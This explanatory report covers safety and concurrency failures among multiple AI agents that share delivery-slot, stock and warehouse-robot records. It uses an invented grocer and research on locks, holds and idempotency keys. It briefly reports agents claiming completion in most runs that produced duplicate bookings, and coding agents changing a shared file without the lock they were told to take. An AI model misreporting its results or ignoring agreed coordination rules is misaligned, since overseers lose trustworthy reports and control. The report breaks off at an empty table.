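# Safety of autonomous AI agents in reservation systems, warehouses and robot fleets: what can go wrong when several operate at once

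## What booking, warehouse and robot agents do and what they share

Companies use AI agents to book travel, manage stock and direct robots. An agent is software that pursues a goal by repeatedly planning, acting through tools and observing the result. Most new ones run on a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Several agents often work at once on the same table of delivery slots, stock count or warehouse floor. Anything that more than one of them can read or change is called shared state. Safety depends on how the agents interact as well as on how reliable each one is. Two agents that each do their job correctly can still sell the same slot twice or send robots into the same aisle, because each acts on information that the other is changing.

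### How an agent works

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes the loop that every such agent runs. The language model plans a step. Surrounding software, called a harness, carries it out, for example by querying a database or clicking on a web page, and returns the outcome to the model as text. The model then plans the next step. The loop repeats until the task is complete or the agent reaches a checkpoint where a person must approve the next action.

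Travel Weekly's *AGENTIC AI TURNS SEARCHES TO SALES* describes one run of the loop from the customer's side. A reporter asked an agent built into a web browser to book a particular flight on the Southwest Airlines site. The agent selected the flight and fare class, filled in the passenger's details and then paused for a check of the booking, as the reporter had requested. After the reporter approved, it paid with the card stored in the airline account. Because time passes between when an agent observes that a seat is free and when it buys the seat, race conditions can arise, which are faults where the result depends on whose action takes effect first.

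An agent can also repeat this loop without making progress. When the consultancy Bain tried to book travel with several kinds of tool, browser agents got stuck on ordinary page elements such as date pickers and looped for 10 to 20 minutes before giving up. No tool reliably reached a payment page. The test is undated and agents have improved quickly, so the failure rate is a poor guide to current products. Bain attributed the failures to airlines building their sites for human visitors and defending them against automated ones, which is slower to change.

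The trade also uses "agent" loosely, and the word can refer to any of three components that work quite differently. A language-model agent accepts instructions in ordinary language, attempts tasks it wasn't specifically programmed for, and may respond differently to the same request if given it twice. An optimiser solves one mathematically stated problem. For instance, a route planner takes the robots' positions, the waiting tasks and a map, and computes the assignment with the least total travel time. The controller on board a robot reads wheel sensors and scanners many times a second and adjusts the motors to keep the robot on its route. Reid and colleagues point out that rule-based automation and self-driving cars also sense and respond in a loop, and that language-model agents stand apart because of their generality. From here on, "agent" alone means a language-model agent.

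The three components fail in different ways. An agent can misread an instruction. An optimiser can calculate correctly but still send robots down a blocked aisle because the map wrongly shows it as open. A controller can keep a robot exactly on course while it carries the wrong crate.

### The systems that agents read and command

An agent usually acts through older, more rigid software. A reservation system is the authoritative record of who has which seat, room, table or delivery slot. It also records what is free, the conditions of each booking, and which places are on hold, meaning temporarily claimed until the customer completes the booking or the hold lapses. Its commands confirm, change or cancel bookings and release holds. A warehouse management system records how many units of each product are in the building, where they are and which are already reserved for orders. It also issues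 tasks for picking goods and refilling shelves. A fleet manager tracks each robot's position, battery charge and current job. It assigns tasks and routes, and it can order a robot to wait or recharge.

Nambi Palanivelu, an executive at the technology services firm Cognizant, said that AI can reason and recommend, but "the system of record has to commit". Mills (2026) reported the conversation, part of a video series presented by Cognizant, in *Seeking Value* for *Newsweek*. Palanivelu's statement is a sound description of good design, but it leaves open how much an agent may ask the system to commit before a person reviews it.

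### What agents decided in 2026

A purchase announced on 12 November 2026 tightly limited what the booking agent could do. FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026) reported that an agent from Booked AI fetched live airline offers through Travelport, which connects airlines with sellers. The traveller then approved a specific booking at a specific price. Mastercard's software tied the approval to the transaction, so a payment that differed from what the traveller had approved would not go through. The card number stayed in a vault that the agent could not access. Travelport's and the airline's systems then made the booking and issued the ticket. The four companies called it a demonstration and gave no date for a commercial service.

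*Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026) reports that Lola can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants. Google has begun a limited test of hotel booking by agents with users in the United States, according to an August report, *Google confirms Agentic hotel booking testing as Booking Holdings consolidates B2B units* (Corry, 2026). Glenn Fogel, who runs Booking.com's parent company, told Fortune (2026) that he hopes to go further: a traveller whose flight looks doubtful would say "yes" once, and the agent would rebook the trip, obtain the refund and order a rental car. One approval would then set off changes in several companies' records, and any of these might fail after the others had succeeded.

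United Airlines said on 11 November that it was banning AI agents from making reservations for travellers, citing security risks and a possible breach of federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. Agents also seem to make few bookings so far. A 12 November headline on PhocusWire's *United Airlines News* page summed up travel executives' view of personal assistants as "Big prospects, few bookings".

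Reid and colleagues list agents that negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits, agents that negotiate freight rates and handle bookings for operators including DHL, and retail pricing systems that respond to competitors' live prices many times a day. In the first two cases, the other party is still mostly human. In warehouses, the Polish robotics firm Nomagic now uses a model in live customer operations that takes in camera images, reads plain-language instructions and moves the robot. *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots* (Constantin, 2026) reports the firm's own figure that robots now cause about half as many calls for human help. Such deployments make it harder to distinguish the agent from the controller, since one model both interprets the instruction and produces the movement.

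Deliberate teams of agents are less common than the publicity suggests. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and concluded that in mid-2026 organisations had plenty of agents but rarely connected them by design. The agents still interacted through shared documents, calendars and code. A shared booking table or stock record connects agents in the same way, even if nobody planned for them to work together.

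### An invented grocer

An invented online grocer, with invented figures, illustrates what these agents share. It sells one-hour delivery slots and fills orders from a warehouse with 200 robots. Six agents, all running on the same commercial language model, handle delivery slots, customer orders, stock, restocking, pricing and robot dispatch. The dispatch agent sets priorities, the fleet manager's route planner (an optimiser) turns them into routes, and each robot has its own controller. People pack at stations along the edge of the floor, and technicians walk onto it to recover stalled robots. Customers' own assistants use the same ordering pages as human shoppers.

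In the table, "changes" includes reading. The bottom row shows the overlaps. It counts the customers' assistants as one, although hundreds may be active at once.

| | Slots and holds | Customer orders | Stock record | Supplier orders | Prices | Warehouse tasks | Robots and floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery-slot agent | changes | reads | – | – | – | reads | reads |
| Customer-order agent | changes | changes | changes | reads | reads | – | – |
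| Stock agent | – | reads | changes | reads | – | changes | – |
| Restocking agent | – | reads | changes | changes | reads | changes | reads |
| Pricing agent | reads | reads | reads | – | changes | – | – |
| Robot-dispatch agent | reads | reads | reads | – | – | changes | changes |
| Customers' assistants | changes | changes | reads | – | reads | – | – |
| Overlap | 3 change, 2 read | 2 change, 5 read | 3 change, 3 read | 1 changes, 2 read | 1 changes, 3 read | 3 change, 1 reads | 1 changes, 2 read |

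Every column involves more than one agent. Slots, stock and warehouse tasks are the most exposed because three parties can change each of them. An agent can also affect others through data that only it can change. For example, only the pricing agent can change prices, but if it halves the price of strawberries, shoppers buy more, the stock falls, and the restocking agent orders a larger delivery based on demand that the discount created. All 200 robots also share the same aisles, chargers and wireless network.

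### Who owns the agents

The grocer's options for handling an overlap depend partly on who governs the agents involved. Reid and colleagues distinguish three arrangements by the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. The grocer's six agents fall into this category because the company can rewrite their instructions, withdraw their permissions or switch them all off. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, which take the form of contracts and common technical infrastructure. If a supplier's sales agent dealt with the grocer's restocking agent under a standing contract, each firm would govern its own agent but could not inspect or correct the other's. In an open environment, no central body governs the agents. The default is distrust, so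 each organisation has to contain and verify every interaction itself.

Customers' assistants can move a system from one arrangement to another without its owner deciding to. Reid and colleagues warn that organisations may class a service as singular because they built it for human customers, and overlook that a customer now sends an agent instead. Such assistants are already on sale. One outside observer told PhocusWire that Muse, Meta's consumer agent, might be able to compare live travel options, complete a booking and manage it afterwards. At the invented grocer, an assistant that signs in for a known customer and can be trusted to follow the terms of use belongs to the federated arrangement, while one that arrives without identification belongs to the open one. Both may try to book the same six o'clock slot as the grocer's own agents, so a single record can fall under all three arrangements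 within a minute.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Ownership determines who can intervene when agents fail, and the agents' goals affect how they fail. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by those goals. A failure to cooperate is miscoordination if the agents have the same goal and conflict if their goals differ. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate where people do not want them to, as in a market that relies on competition.

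At the invented grocer, the delivery-slot agent might close a van's last delivery slot because the van is full while the customer-order agent is confirming that slot to a shopper. This is miscoordination, because both agents have the same goal of giving the van the right load. Conflict would arise if many assistants each held three slots to keep their owners' options open, leaving other shoppers with none. It would be collusion if the grocer's pricing agent and a rival's both settled at a higher price because each had stopped undercutting the other, even if they exchanged no messages.

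The boundaries are less clear in practice. The grocer's six agents have one owner, but the pricing agent may have a target for waste and the restocking agent a target for full shelves, and the strawberry discount then makes them work against each other. Whether this counts as miscoordination or conflict depends on whether one looks at the owner's goal or the agents' targets. The distinction affects the remedy, because better communication helps agents that share a goal, but when their targets are opposed, someone needs to change or rank the targets. Hammond and colleagues also allow for risks that come from incompetence or vulnerability and have little to do with the agents' goals. A wrong stock count passed from agent to agent is one example.

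### Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

Suppose the invented grocer's delivery-slot agent opens evening slots whose orders will occupy 150 robots between five and six o'clock, and the restocking agent schedules shelf refills that need 90 robots in the same hour. Each agent checks that its own plan needs no more than the fleet's 200 robots, but neither checks the total, which is 240. Testing either agent alone would never expose the fault, because neither breaks its own rule.

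The grocer could give each agent a fixed share of the robots, say 120 for orders and 80 for refills. Testing each agent separately would then be enough for this one resource, but robots would sit idle whenever one agent had little to do. This approach works only for resources that someone has thought to divide. Reid and colleagues say more generally that failures of interaction cannot be broken down into failures of individual agents, so the whole system should be governed and tested. Hammond and colleagues add that errors which are tolerable in isolation can compound in a network.

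These risks do not make every installation with several agents dangerous. Hammond and colleagues cite automated warehouses as highly controlled settings that avoid the most severe multi-agent risks, and Reid and colleagues found that some narrow commercial systems pass a task from one agent to the next, often with only one active at a time. The invented grocer is more exposed than either because its agents act at the same time and outsiders can write to two of its records. There is little evidence from real deployments of this kind. Companies have little reason to publish failures they caught internally, and Reid and colleagues note that the public record is mostly the most dramatic cases.

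### Harm to people and loss of money or service

A double-booked delivery slot wastes a customer's evening and the grocer has to pay a refund, but money cannot undo an injury to a technician struck by a robot. Reid and colleagues accept that an organisation may tolerate a higher failure rate where the potential harm is minor, and ask for stronger and more numerous controls where the stakes are high. A grocer might reasonably accept one double booking in ten thousand orders, but could not apply the same reasoning to robots colliding with staff.

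Whether a failure can injure someone doesn't depend only on whether it involves a robot. Robots can block an aisle for an hour and only delay deliveries. The customer-order agent moves no machinery, but it could replace an out-of-stock biscuit with one that contains nuts because the product record lacks an allergen entry. For the physical hazards, engineers can add a safety layer, which is simple, separately verified equipment that stops a robot when a person is in its path, whatever the agents have decided. This equipment can't prevent an unsafe substitution, so the grocer has to check its order and product records, as well as the warehouse floor, for ways people could be injured.

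## Two agents changing the same booking or stock record

In the invented grocer example, the van has one place left for six o'clock. The customer-order agent reads the slot record for one shopper and finds the free place. A few seconds later, another shopper's assistant reads the same record and finds it too. The customer-order agent checks that its shopper's goods are in stock and then books. The assistant asks its owner to approve the delivery charge and then books as well. Both shoppers now expect a six o'clock delivery, but the van has room for only one of their orders.

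Agents can also damage shared records less visibly. In a lost update, one agent's change erases another's. Suppose the stock record shows 40 punnets of strawberries. The stock agent reads 40, learns that six have gone mouldy and writes 34. The customer-order agent, which also read 40, sells ten and writes 30. The record now shows 30 punnets, but only 24 good ones remain, because the second write erased the deduction for the mouldy ones. *S-Bus* (2026) defines the fault this way: two agents read the same version of a record, and both write as if it were still current, without reading again after the first write. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, reproduced a silent lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance. Amazon's cloud outage of October 2025 began when a delayed program overwrote newer settings with older ones.

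Two agents can break a rule even without changing the same record. Suppose one van carries both the five o'clock and six o'clock orders. It holds 40 crates, and existing orders fill 38. One agent adds a two-crate order to the five o'clock slot while another adds one to the six o'clock slot. Each calculates a total of 40, but the van ends up with 42. Database engineers call this write skew. *Token Budgets* (2026) measured a case with three agents that shared a spending cap of 60 units. All three checked the cap before any had spent, then each spent 23, and they exceeded the cap in all 30 runs. When a lock made them check one at a time and each reserved its spending in advance, they stayed within the cap in all 30 runs.

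The usual standard for ruling out such faults is serializability, which requires simultaneous work to produce the same result as doing the same jobs one after another in some order. If the two shoppers' agents had worked in turn, the second would have found the six o'clock slot full. The stock record would have ended at 24 in either order, and the agent with the later crate order would have found no room on the van.

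A database can enforce this standard only within a transaction, a group of reads and writes that it treats as one unit. An agent typically reads in one transaction, decides what to do, and writes in another. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a purchasing agent whose stock reading goes out of date while it prepares an order. The order and the stock change touch different records, so a database that checks only for overlapping writes accepts both. Facts outside the database are even harder to protect. In a scenario Khan constructed, a flight-booking agent reads a travel date of 14 June and starts drafting its request. The traveller then moves the trip to 21 June, but the agent still books the 14th, and the airline's records remain consistent despite the error.

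### Why slow agents clash more often

For a double booking, a rival has to arrive between the moment an agent checks the slot and the moment it books. Suppose that rival bookings arrive at random at an average rate r, and that the agent takes time t between checking and booking. On average, rt rivals arrive in the gap. If they arrive independently of one another, the chance that none does is e^(−rt), so the chance of a clash is

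1 − e^(−rt)

If rivals arrive at an average rate of two a minute and an agent takes 30 seconds between checking and booking, rt is 1 and the chance that at least one rival arrives in that gap is about 63%. At the same arrival rate, the chance is about 0.17% for a conventional booking program that takes 50 milliseconds.

*Held While Waiting* (Sreenivasa, 2026) gives realistic values for t. On Amazon's service for running agents, customer-service agents waited a median of 2.7 seconds for each reply from the language model and then computed for an estimated 5 to 40 milliseconds. At two rivals a minute, a gap of one model reply gives a 9% chance of a clash. A whole conversation lasted 33 seconds on average, so an agent that checked the slot at the start and booked at the end would clash about 67% of the time. Faster servers at the grocer would barely change this, because the agent spends nearly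 all of the gap waiting for the model.

The formula assumes that rivals arrive independently and at a steady rate. For an unpopular slot with one rival an hour, a 30-second gap carries a 0.8% risk. But if the grocer releases next week's slots at a fixed hour, shoppers arrive in a burst, and a calculation based on the average rate badly understates the risk at that moment.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested simulated agents on PostgreSQL, a widely used database. The agents paused for 0.3 seconds between reading a record and changing it, while 16 rival programs each made 20 changes a second at random times. In unprotected attempts, a rival change landed during the pause 74% of the time, and 66% of attempts ended in an unsafe change. Most of the difference between the two figures comes from the tenth of rival changes that the researchers had made harmless.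 The test was deliberately crowded, but it shows that a pause much shorter than one model reply can lead to unsafe changes on a busy record.

### Locking the slot

A lock gives one agent exclusive use of a record until that agent releases it. The customer-order agent would lock the six o'clock slot before checking it, and the assistant would have to wait. This prevents the double booking as long as the system refuses every change from an agent without the lock. But if each agent holds the lock for 30 seconds while it decides what to do, only two agents a minute can use the slot, and a shopper who wants to cancel has to wait in the same queue.

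Cursor, which makes a coding tool, tried locks with agents that claimed tasks from a shared file. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Some crashed while holding a lock, some never released theirs, and some changed the file without obtaining one. Cursor says more prompting did not help. The agents could ignore the lock because they had only been instructed to respect it. At the grocer, the reservation system would have to enforce the lock and release it if the agent holding it stopped responding.

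Locks can also cause deadlock, in which each party waits for something another party holds. The customer-order agent might lock the six o'clock slot and then need a shopper's order record, while the shopper's assistant has locked that record and needs the slot. Programmers prevent this by making every party take locks in the same sequence, such as the slot before the order record. A language-model agent often discovers which records it needs only as it works, which makes a fixed sequence hard to follow.

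Most booking software avoids long waits by locking a record only for the few milliseconds it takes to recheck availability and write the booking. An agent can use the same short lock if it finishes reasoning before it submits the booking as a single command.

### Checking again at the moment of booking

Under optimistic control, agents read records and plan changes without locks. When a change is about to become final, called the commit, the system checks that nothing relevant has changed since the agent read the record. The simplest check uses a version number. Both agents read the slot record at version 17. The customer-order agent sends a command to book the slot if the version is still 17. The command succeeds and raises the version to 18. The assistant's command also requires version 17, so the reservation system rejects it.

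The clash formula still applies, but it now gives the chance of wasted work. An agent that takes 30 seconds to decide on a slot that attracts two rivals a minute has a 63% chance of finding that something has changed. The shopper loses the slot but finds out immediately, which is much better than waiting at home for a delivery that never arrives.

A version check also rejects some bookings unnecessarily, because correcting a driver's note raises the version just as a booking does. When Zheng and colleagues placed harmless changes between reading and writing, a version check blocked 80% of the safe actions that followed. A check of the condition itself, such as "at least one place is free", blocked none of them. It also blocked every unsafe change of the kinds the researchers had specified, but it missed all five hazards they had left out, including an approval that expired between the agent's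 read and write. Similarly, if a grocer's system checked for a free place but not the van's crate limit, it would not stop bookings that overload the van.

Safety also depends on whether the agent or the surrounding software supplies the version number. When agents supplied it, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe changes. In 44% of its proposals, one small model gave a different number from the one it had been shown, and occasionally the wrong number happened to match the record's new version. There were no unsafe changes when the software recorded the version when the agent read the record.

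For the van rule, the check has to cover both slots, and even that may not be enough. Zheng and colleagues tested a comparable rule, that nobody may delete a file while another table still refers to it, by adding a check of that table to the delete command. When a new reference and a deletion overlapped, the deletion still went ahead in all 100 trials, because the check used a view of the table from before the reference became final. Making both writers take the same lock first eliminated the failures and added about 0.2 milliseconds. At the grocer, any command that adds crates to either slot would briefly lock the van's record, add up the load and then book.

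An agent whose change is rejected may try again. Zheng and colleagues saw unsafe retries in 48% of cases when they told agents only that the version had changed and gave them a possibly outdated copy of the record. The rate fell to 1.6% when the notice named the failed condition and its current value. The database would block these retries anyway, but the clearer notice saves time and reduces repeated traffic. The test used small models that can run on a single machine, so the improvement may be smaller for stronger models.

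### Holds that lapse

A hold suits slow agents and human shoppers better than a lock. An assistant can put a ten-minute hold on the last six o'clock slot with one quick command, then ask its owner to approve the charge. Other agents find the slot taken and move on without waiting. If the assistant crashes, the hold expires and the slot becomes available again.

The weak point is that the hold can expire during payment. Suppose the owner approves after nine minutes and fifty seconds and the payment takes twenty seconds. The hold expires, another shopper takes the place, and then the payment succeeds. The reservation system therefore has to check that the hold is still valid when it makes the booking. It should also reserve the money on the card first and collect it only once the booking is final.

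The length of a hold is a compromise, because short holds expire before slow shoppers finish and long ones keep places empty. Sreenivasa measured the effect of slow release on a different resource, the separate computing environment that Amazon's service reserves for each conversation. A conversation lasted 33 seconds on average, but its environment stayed reserved for another 15 minutes unless the client closed it. Without that step, the same traffic tied up 28 times as many environments. An assistant that gives up on a slot should release its hold at once, but other people's assistants are under no obligation to do so, and the problem grows when many assistants hold slots at the same time.

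### Repeated requests

A single agent can double-book if it sends a booking, receives no reply and sends it again, not knowing that the first request went through. Some actions, such as closing a slot, are idempotent, which means that repeating them has no further effect. Adding a booking is not idempotent, but the agent can prevent a duplicate by giving the original request and the retry the same label, called an idempotency key. If the reservation system has already carried out a request with that label, it returns the original result and does nothing more.

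Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models in 25,930 runs on simulated services that lost replies, delayed requests or delivered them twice. When a request had succeeded and only the reply was missing, the strongest models usually checked the record before retrying and created duplicates in 0.5% of runs. When the first request was still on its way, checking found nothing, and the same models created duplicates in 56% of runs. Li proves that checking alone cannot prevent duplicates unless there is a known limit on how long a request may be in transit. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, only 84% of runs finished with exactly one effect, even with an hour's wait before checking.

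Offering idempotency keys for every action cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. In 90% of the runs that had produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so the grocer could not rely on its agents' reports to find double bookings.

A key can't prevent a duplicate booking if the retry carries a different one. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) found that one model reused a valid key in 10 of 40 decisions when the instructions called an additional key a "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when they called it an "Alternative key string". Two stronger models reused the valid key every time. The way software builds the key can also cause a mismatch. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a key computed from the agent's identity, the action, its details and a time period. If the customer-order agent times out and the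 shopper's own assistant then tries, their different identities produce different keys, and the grocer gets two bookings. The ordering system could avoid this by issuing one key for each basket and requiring every agent to use it.

Services also delete keys eventually, after 24 hours by default in the design that *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes. A key doesn't help when two shoppers compete for the last place, because their requests are different.

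### Undoing a booking

A booking also involves several systems that no single transaction covers. A saga splits such a job into steps, each with a compensating action that reverses it as far as possible. To fill the last six o'clock place, the grocer might book it, reserve the goods, charge the card, email a confirmation and send a picking task to the warehouse. If the charge fails, the software releases the goods and then the place.

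Compensation cannot restore everything. The grocer can send a second email apologising for a confirmation, but the shopper may already have turned down another delivery. If a robot has already collected the crate, cancelling the picking task does not put it back. The fleet manager has to schedule another trip through the same aisles, and frozen food may have thawed by the time it returns. Other agents may also have reacted in the meantime. If the restocking agent ordered more ice cream because the reservation had lowered the available stock, releasing the reserved tubs leaves the grocer with too much.

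To limit the damage, the grocer should first complete the steps it can reverse, and send the email and the robot only when the booking and the payment are final. He and Yu warn about agents that record "order placed" before the database has confirmed the order. Such an agent will tell the shopper about a booking that may not exist, so the software should send the confirmation only after it receives the database's receipt.

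### CoAgent's measured failure

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, recorded a case in which two agents both reported success but left a wrong result. The agents worked on a live system run by Kubernetes, software that manages the parts of an online service across many machines. A faulty update had put the wrong software version on the geo, profile and reservation services. Agent A had to find every affected service and restore the correct version. Agent B had to prepare a trial copy of geo that ran the same version as geo and would receive a small share of visitors at the next release.

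Agent A listed the services and planned to repair the three faulty ones. At 4.5 seconds agent B read geo's version, which was still wrong, and at 6.1 seconds it created the copy with that version. Agent A repaired its three services at 8.2 seconds, but the copy kept the wrong version. If A had finished before B started, B would have copied the repaired version. If B had finished first, A would have found the copy and repaired it as a fourth faulty service. Neither order leaves the copy with the wrong version, so the result is not serializable. The error would also have gone unnoticed for a while, because the copy was not yet running and could not trigger an alarm until the release sent visitors to it.

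The services almost certainly belong to HotelReservation, a test application. *Practical Efficient Microservice Autoscaling with QoS Assurance* (2022) says its users look for nearby hotels and reserve rooms. The service names match, as *Dissecting Service Mesh Overheads* (2022) lists Geo, Profile and Reserve among the services the application calls. Lyu and colleagues do not name the application when they describe the case, but they took the repair task from AIOpsLab, a suite of maintenance tasks for live systems, and they list HotelReservation among its applications. The agents were maintaining the hotel-booking software, and neither booked a room.

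Agent A's closing check listed the new copy, but A dismissed it as outside its task. A more thorough agent might have looked at the copy's version, so Lyu and colleagues go a little too far when they say that no stronger model would have acted differently. Even so, the grocer's bookings could hardly depend on one agent noticing what another has left behind.

### Ten workloads that were built to conflict

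Lyu and colleagues then took five tasks from AIOpsLab and five from WorkBench, a simulated office with email, calendars and customer records. For each task they wrote a second task that would conflict with it, and they ran each pair ten times under each method. A trial passed only if the result matched that of running the two agents one after the other, in either order. Without coordination, 13% of trials passed. Because the researchers chose every pair for its conflict, this figure measures how often uncoordinated agents handle conflicts correctly, not how often conflicts occur in ordinary work.

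The table compares each method with running the agents one at a time. Tokens are the units of text that model providers charge for. The last column gives the time for the case with the trial copy of geo.

| Method | Average speed | Token cost | Problems | Trial-copy case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 1× | 1× | – | 50.2 s, correct |
| No coordination | about 1.5× | about 1× | 13% of trials passed | 31.8 s, wrong |
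| Locking | 1.04× | higher | 0.81 deadlocks per trial | 53.1 s, correct |
| Optimistic control | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 restarts per trial | 63.7 s, correct |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | 1.15× | 5 misjudged notices in 100 trials | 32.8 s, correct |

Locking and optimistic control both made the results much more reliable but lost nearly all the time the agents had saved by working together. Agents read a lot of data when they start a task, so under locking each soon held a lock on something the other needed. In the trial-copy case they deadlocked after about 16 seconds, and the system made agent B start again. Under optimistic control, B finished its work and then had to discard all of it because A had changed services that B had read.

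CoAgent relies on a language model's ability to judge whether a change matters to its plan. The software gives the agents a fixed order at the start and lets them work at the same time. When an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has already read, the software notifies the later-ranked agent, which decides whether its plan still holds and repairs only the affected steps. If changes to the same item arrive in the wrong order, the software itself undoes and reapplies them, using a reversal that each tool prepared in advance. In the trial-copy case, agent B received notice that geo's version had changed and corrected that one setting, completing the repair 6.4 seconds after A's change.

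Notices go only from earlier-ranked to later-ranked agents. If they went both ways, the agents could fall into livelock, in which they keep working without making progress. Lyu and colleagues give the example of two agents that must each set their number to half of the other's. Every change would prompt another, so the agents would never finish.

The result is guaranteed to be serializable only if each agent succeeds when it works alone, acts only through tools that declare what they read and change, and judges every notice correctly. In 5 of 100 trials, an agent misjudged the relevance of a notice it had received. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The researchers used an inexpensive model and expect stronger ones to do better. At a 5% error rate, the grocer would still need its reservation system to refuse a second booking for the last place,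 whatever the agents had decided.

Emails and payments cannot be reversed, so CoAgent delays them until every earlier-ranked agent has finished. At the grocer, this could leave a shopper waiting for a confirmation while an unrelated agent completes a long job. Every agent must also work through CoAgent's tools, which the grocer could arrange for its own six agents but not for its customers' assistants.

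### How many failures are race conditions?

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that many apparent failures of communication between agents are failures of concurrency control, the management of simultaneous work on shared data. They point to the same mismatch of speeds as the clash formula, in which a model's reasoning takes seconds or minutes while its actions take milliseconds. They recommend that designers provide conflict detection and controlled access from the start.

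They also argue that more capable models won't solve the problem by themselves, because a conflict becomes almost certain as the number of agents grows, however good the model is. The formula supports this for a single busy record. With ten rivals a minute and a 30-second gap, the chance of a clash is over 99%. Some of their evidence comes from a coding system called CAID, in which several agents did better than one only when each worked in its own copy of the files. The system scored 63.3% with separate copies, 55.5% with a shared copy and 57.2% with a single agent.

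Researchers disagree about how many failures this explains. Cemri and colleagues' 2025 study of failed multi-agent runs classed 36.9% of failures as "inter-agent misalignment", which Yang and colleagues attribute to outdated readings and inconsistent data. Khan treats misalignment in the same line of research as a different kind of failure, one of reasoning and coordination, and argues that such studies largely miss race conditions because their tests rarely make agents compete for shared data. Khan's reading seems safer, because agents can misunderstand each other even when they take turns, so the category probably mixes both causes. Rerunning the failed tasks one agent at a time would help separate them, since failures caused by race conditions would disappear.

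In Khan's experiments, agents acted on outdated data in 1%, 35% or 100% of sessions, depending on the type of work. Khan designed the workloads to produce the extremes, so these figures are not estimates of how often this happens in practice.

Yang and colleagues discuss the overhead of locking and optimistic control only in general terms. They conclude that the better choice depends on how often agents conflict, and measurements support this. Lyu and colleagues found that optimistic control nearly doubled the token cost in contested workloads. Khan, who also provides machine-checked proofs for several protocols, found that a related method added only about 8% to the cost on one workload, while locking multiplied the cost by up to 1.6 or 2.3, depending on the model. CoAgent adapts database methods to agents, as Yang and colleagues recommend, but it also relies on the models' judgement, which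 they do not trust to prevent conflicts without enforced rules.

### When a single gatekeeper is enough

For the last delivery slot, the grocer can use a simpler method than CoAgent. It can send every change to slots, van loads and stock through one gatekeeper, a program that handles commands one at a time. An agent can take as long as it needs to decide, then submit a single command to book the slot if it is free, the van has room and the goods are in stock. The gatekeeper checks all three conditions and makes all the changes in one transaction. This also works for customers' assistants, because the grocer does not have to trust them or know how they reason.

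The gatekeeper has to check that commands follow the rules as well as put them in order. In *OutfitterBench* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents ran a simulated rental shop whose system confirmed bookings without checking whether the equipment would be available. Some agents, each working alone, took bookings that conflicted with their own earlier ones.

The gatekeeper should also be ordinary software rather than a language model. If it called a language model for each command, at 2.7 seconds a reply, it could handle about 22 commands a minute. The database checks that Zheng and colleagues measured took less than a millisecond. Lin reports that Cursor added an integrator role to resolve conflicts between its coding agents and found that it created more bottlenecks than it solved.

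Someone still has to decide which request succeeds when two conflict. *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (2026) points out that handling requests in order of arrival can change who gets a scarce item even when everyone's intentions stay the same. Rejecting all conflicting requests is neutral but may block useful work. First come, first served would give the grocer's last slots to the shoppers with the fastest assistants. The grocer might accept this, or collect requests for a minute and draw lots, but it should choose the rule deliberately.

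A gatekeeper is less useful for long jobs that depend on many readings. If an agent spends twenty minutes replanning tomorrow's deliveries, its final command would have to list every fact the plan relies on. The system often cannot reconstruct that list by itself. S-Bus tries to do so from network traffic, but in a coding test 74% of the agents' readings left no trace, according to Lyu and colleagues. The cheapest remedy may be to run such a job alone. In their tests, working one at a time gave the most reliable results at the lowest token cost. CoAgent finished 1.4 times as fast, but that matters little for a plan the grocer doesn't need until morning.

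The gatekeeper controls only the grocer's own records. It cannot make a bank's payment and a delivery booking succeed or fail together, so those still need a saga. It also cannot keep two robots out of the same aisle by sequencing their tasks, because a robot still takes up floor space after the database has processed its command.

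## Many agents sending the same request at once

The gatekeeper can stop the grocer in our example from selling the last six o'clock slot twice, but it can handle only so many requests. Suppose some shoppers tell their assistants to watch for a cancelled slot on Friday evening, and each assistant checks every ten seconds. One assistant makes 8,640 checks a day, which the grocer would hardly notice. Five hundred make 50 checks a second on records that the stock and robot-dispatch agents also read. If the database slows down, picking tasks reach the warehouse late, even though every assistant has done only what its owner asked.

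### Searches per booking

Airlines have had this problem for decades. The travel industry tracks it with the look-to-book ratio, the number of searches a system receives for each booking. At 1,000:1, the income from one sale has to cover the computing cost of a thousand searches.

The ratio of searches to bookings depends on where one counts the searches. *Look-to-Book Explosion in Aviation*, an article by Semyvolos for a software firm that sells search optimisation, quotes the consultant Mark Lenahan on how one search becomes many. A price-comparison site may pass a traveller's query to as many as fifteen travel agencies, each with its own suppliers, which can result in hundreds of requests. A search for the cheapest dates in a month produces about 450 requests, close to the 435 possible pairs of a departure date and a later return date in a 30-day month.

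Most published figures come from companies that sell a remedy. Amadeus, which runs booking systems for airlines, gave its estimates to PhocusWire's *Airline system look to book ratios soar expected to go 10x higher* (2015) while piloting a product to absorb the traffic. OAG sells flight data and wants travel sites to show rough price ranges before exact fares. One of its executives, Burke, gives its estimates in *Look-to-book and the end of the old travel tech architecture*. The best-known forecast comes from Sebastien Gibergues, a consultant who spent 25 years at Amadeus, in PhocusWire's *You thought 20,000 search transactions for one ticket sold was bad* (March 2025). IATA's *Addressing NDC scalability challenges in the leisure market* (2019) draws on more than 25 industry interviews, but IATA, the airlines' trade association, also promotes NDC, the data standard the study discusses.

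| Searches per booking | Period or channel | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
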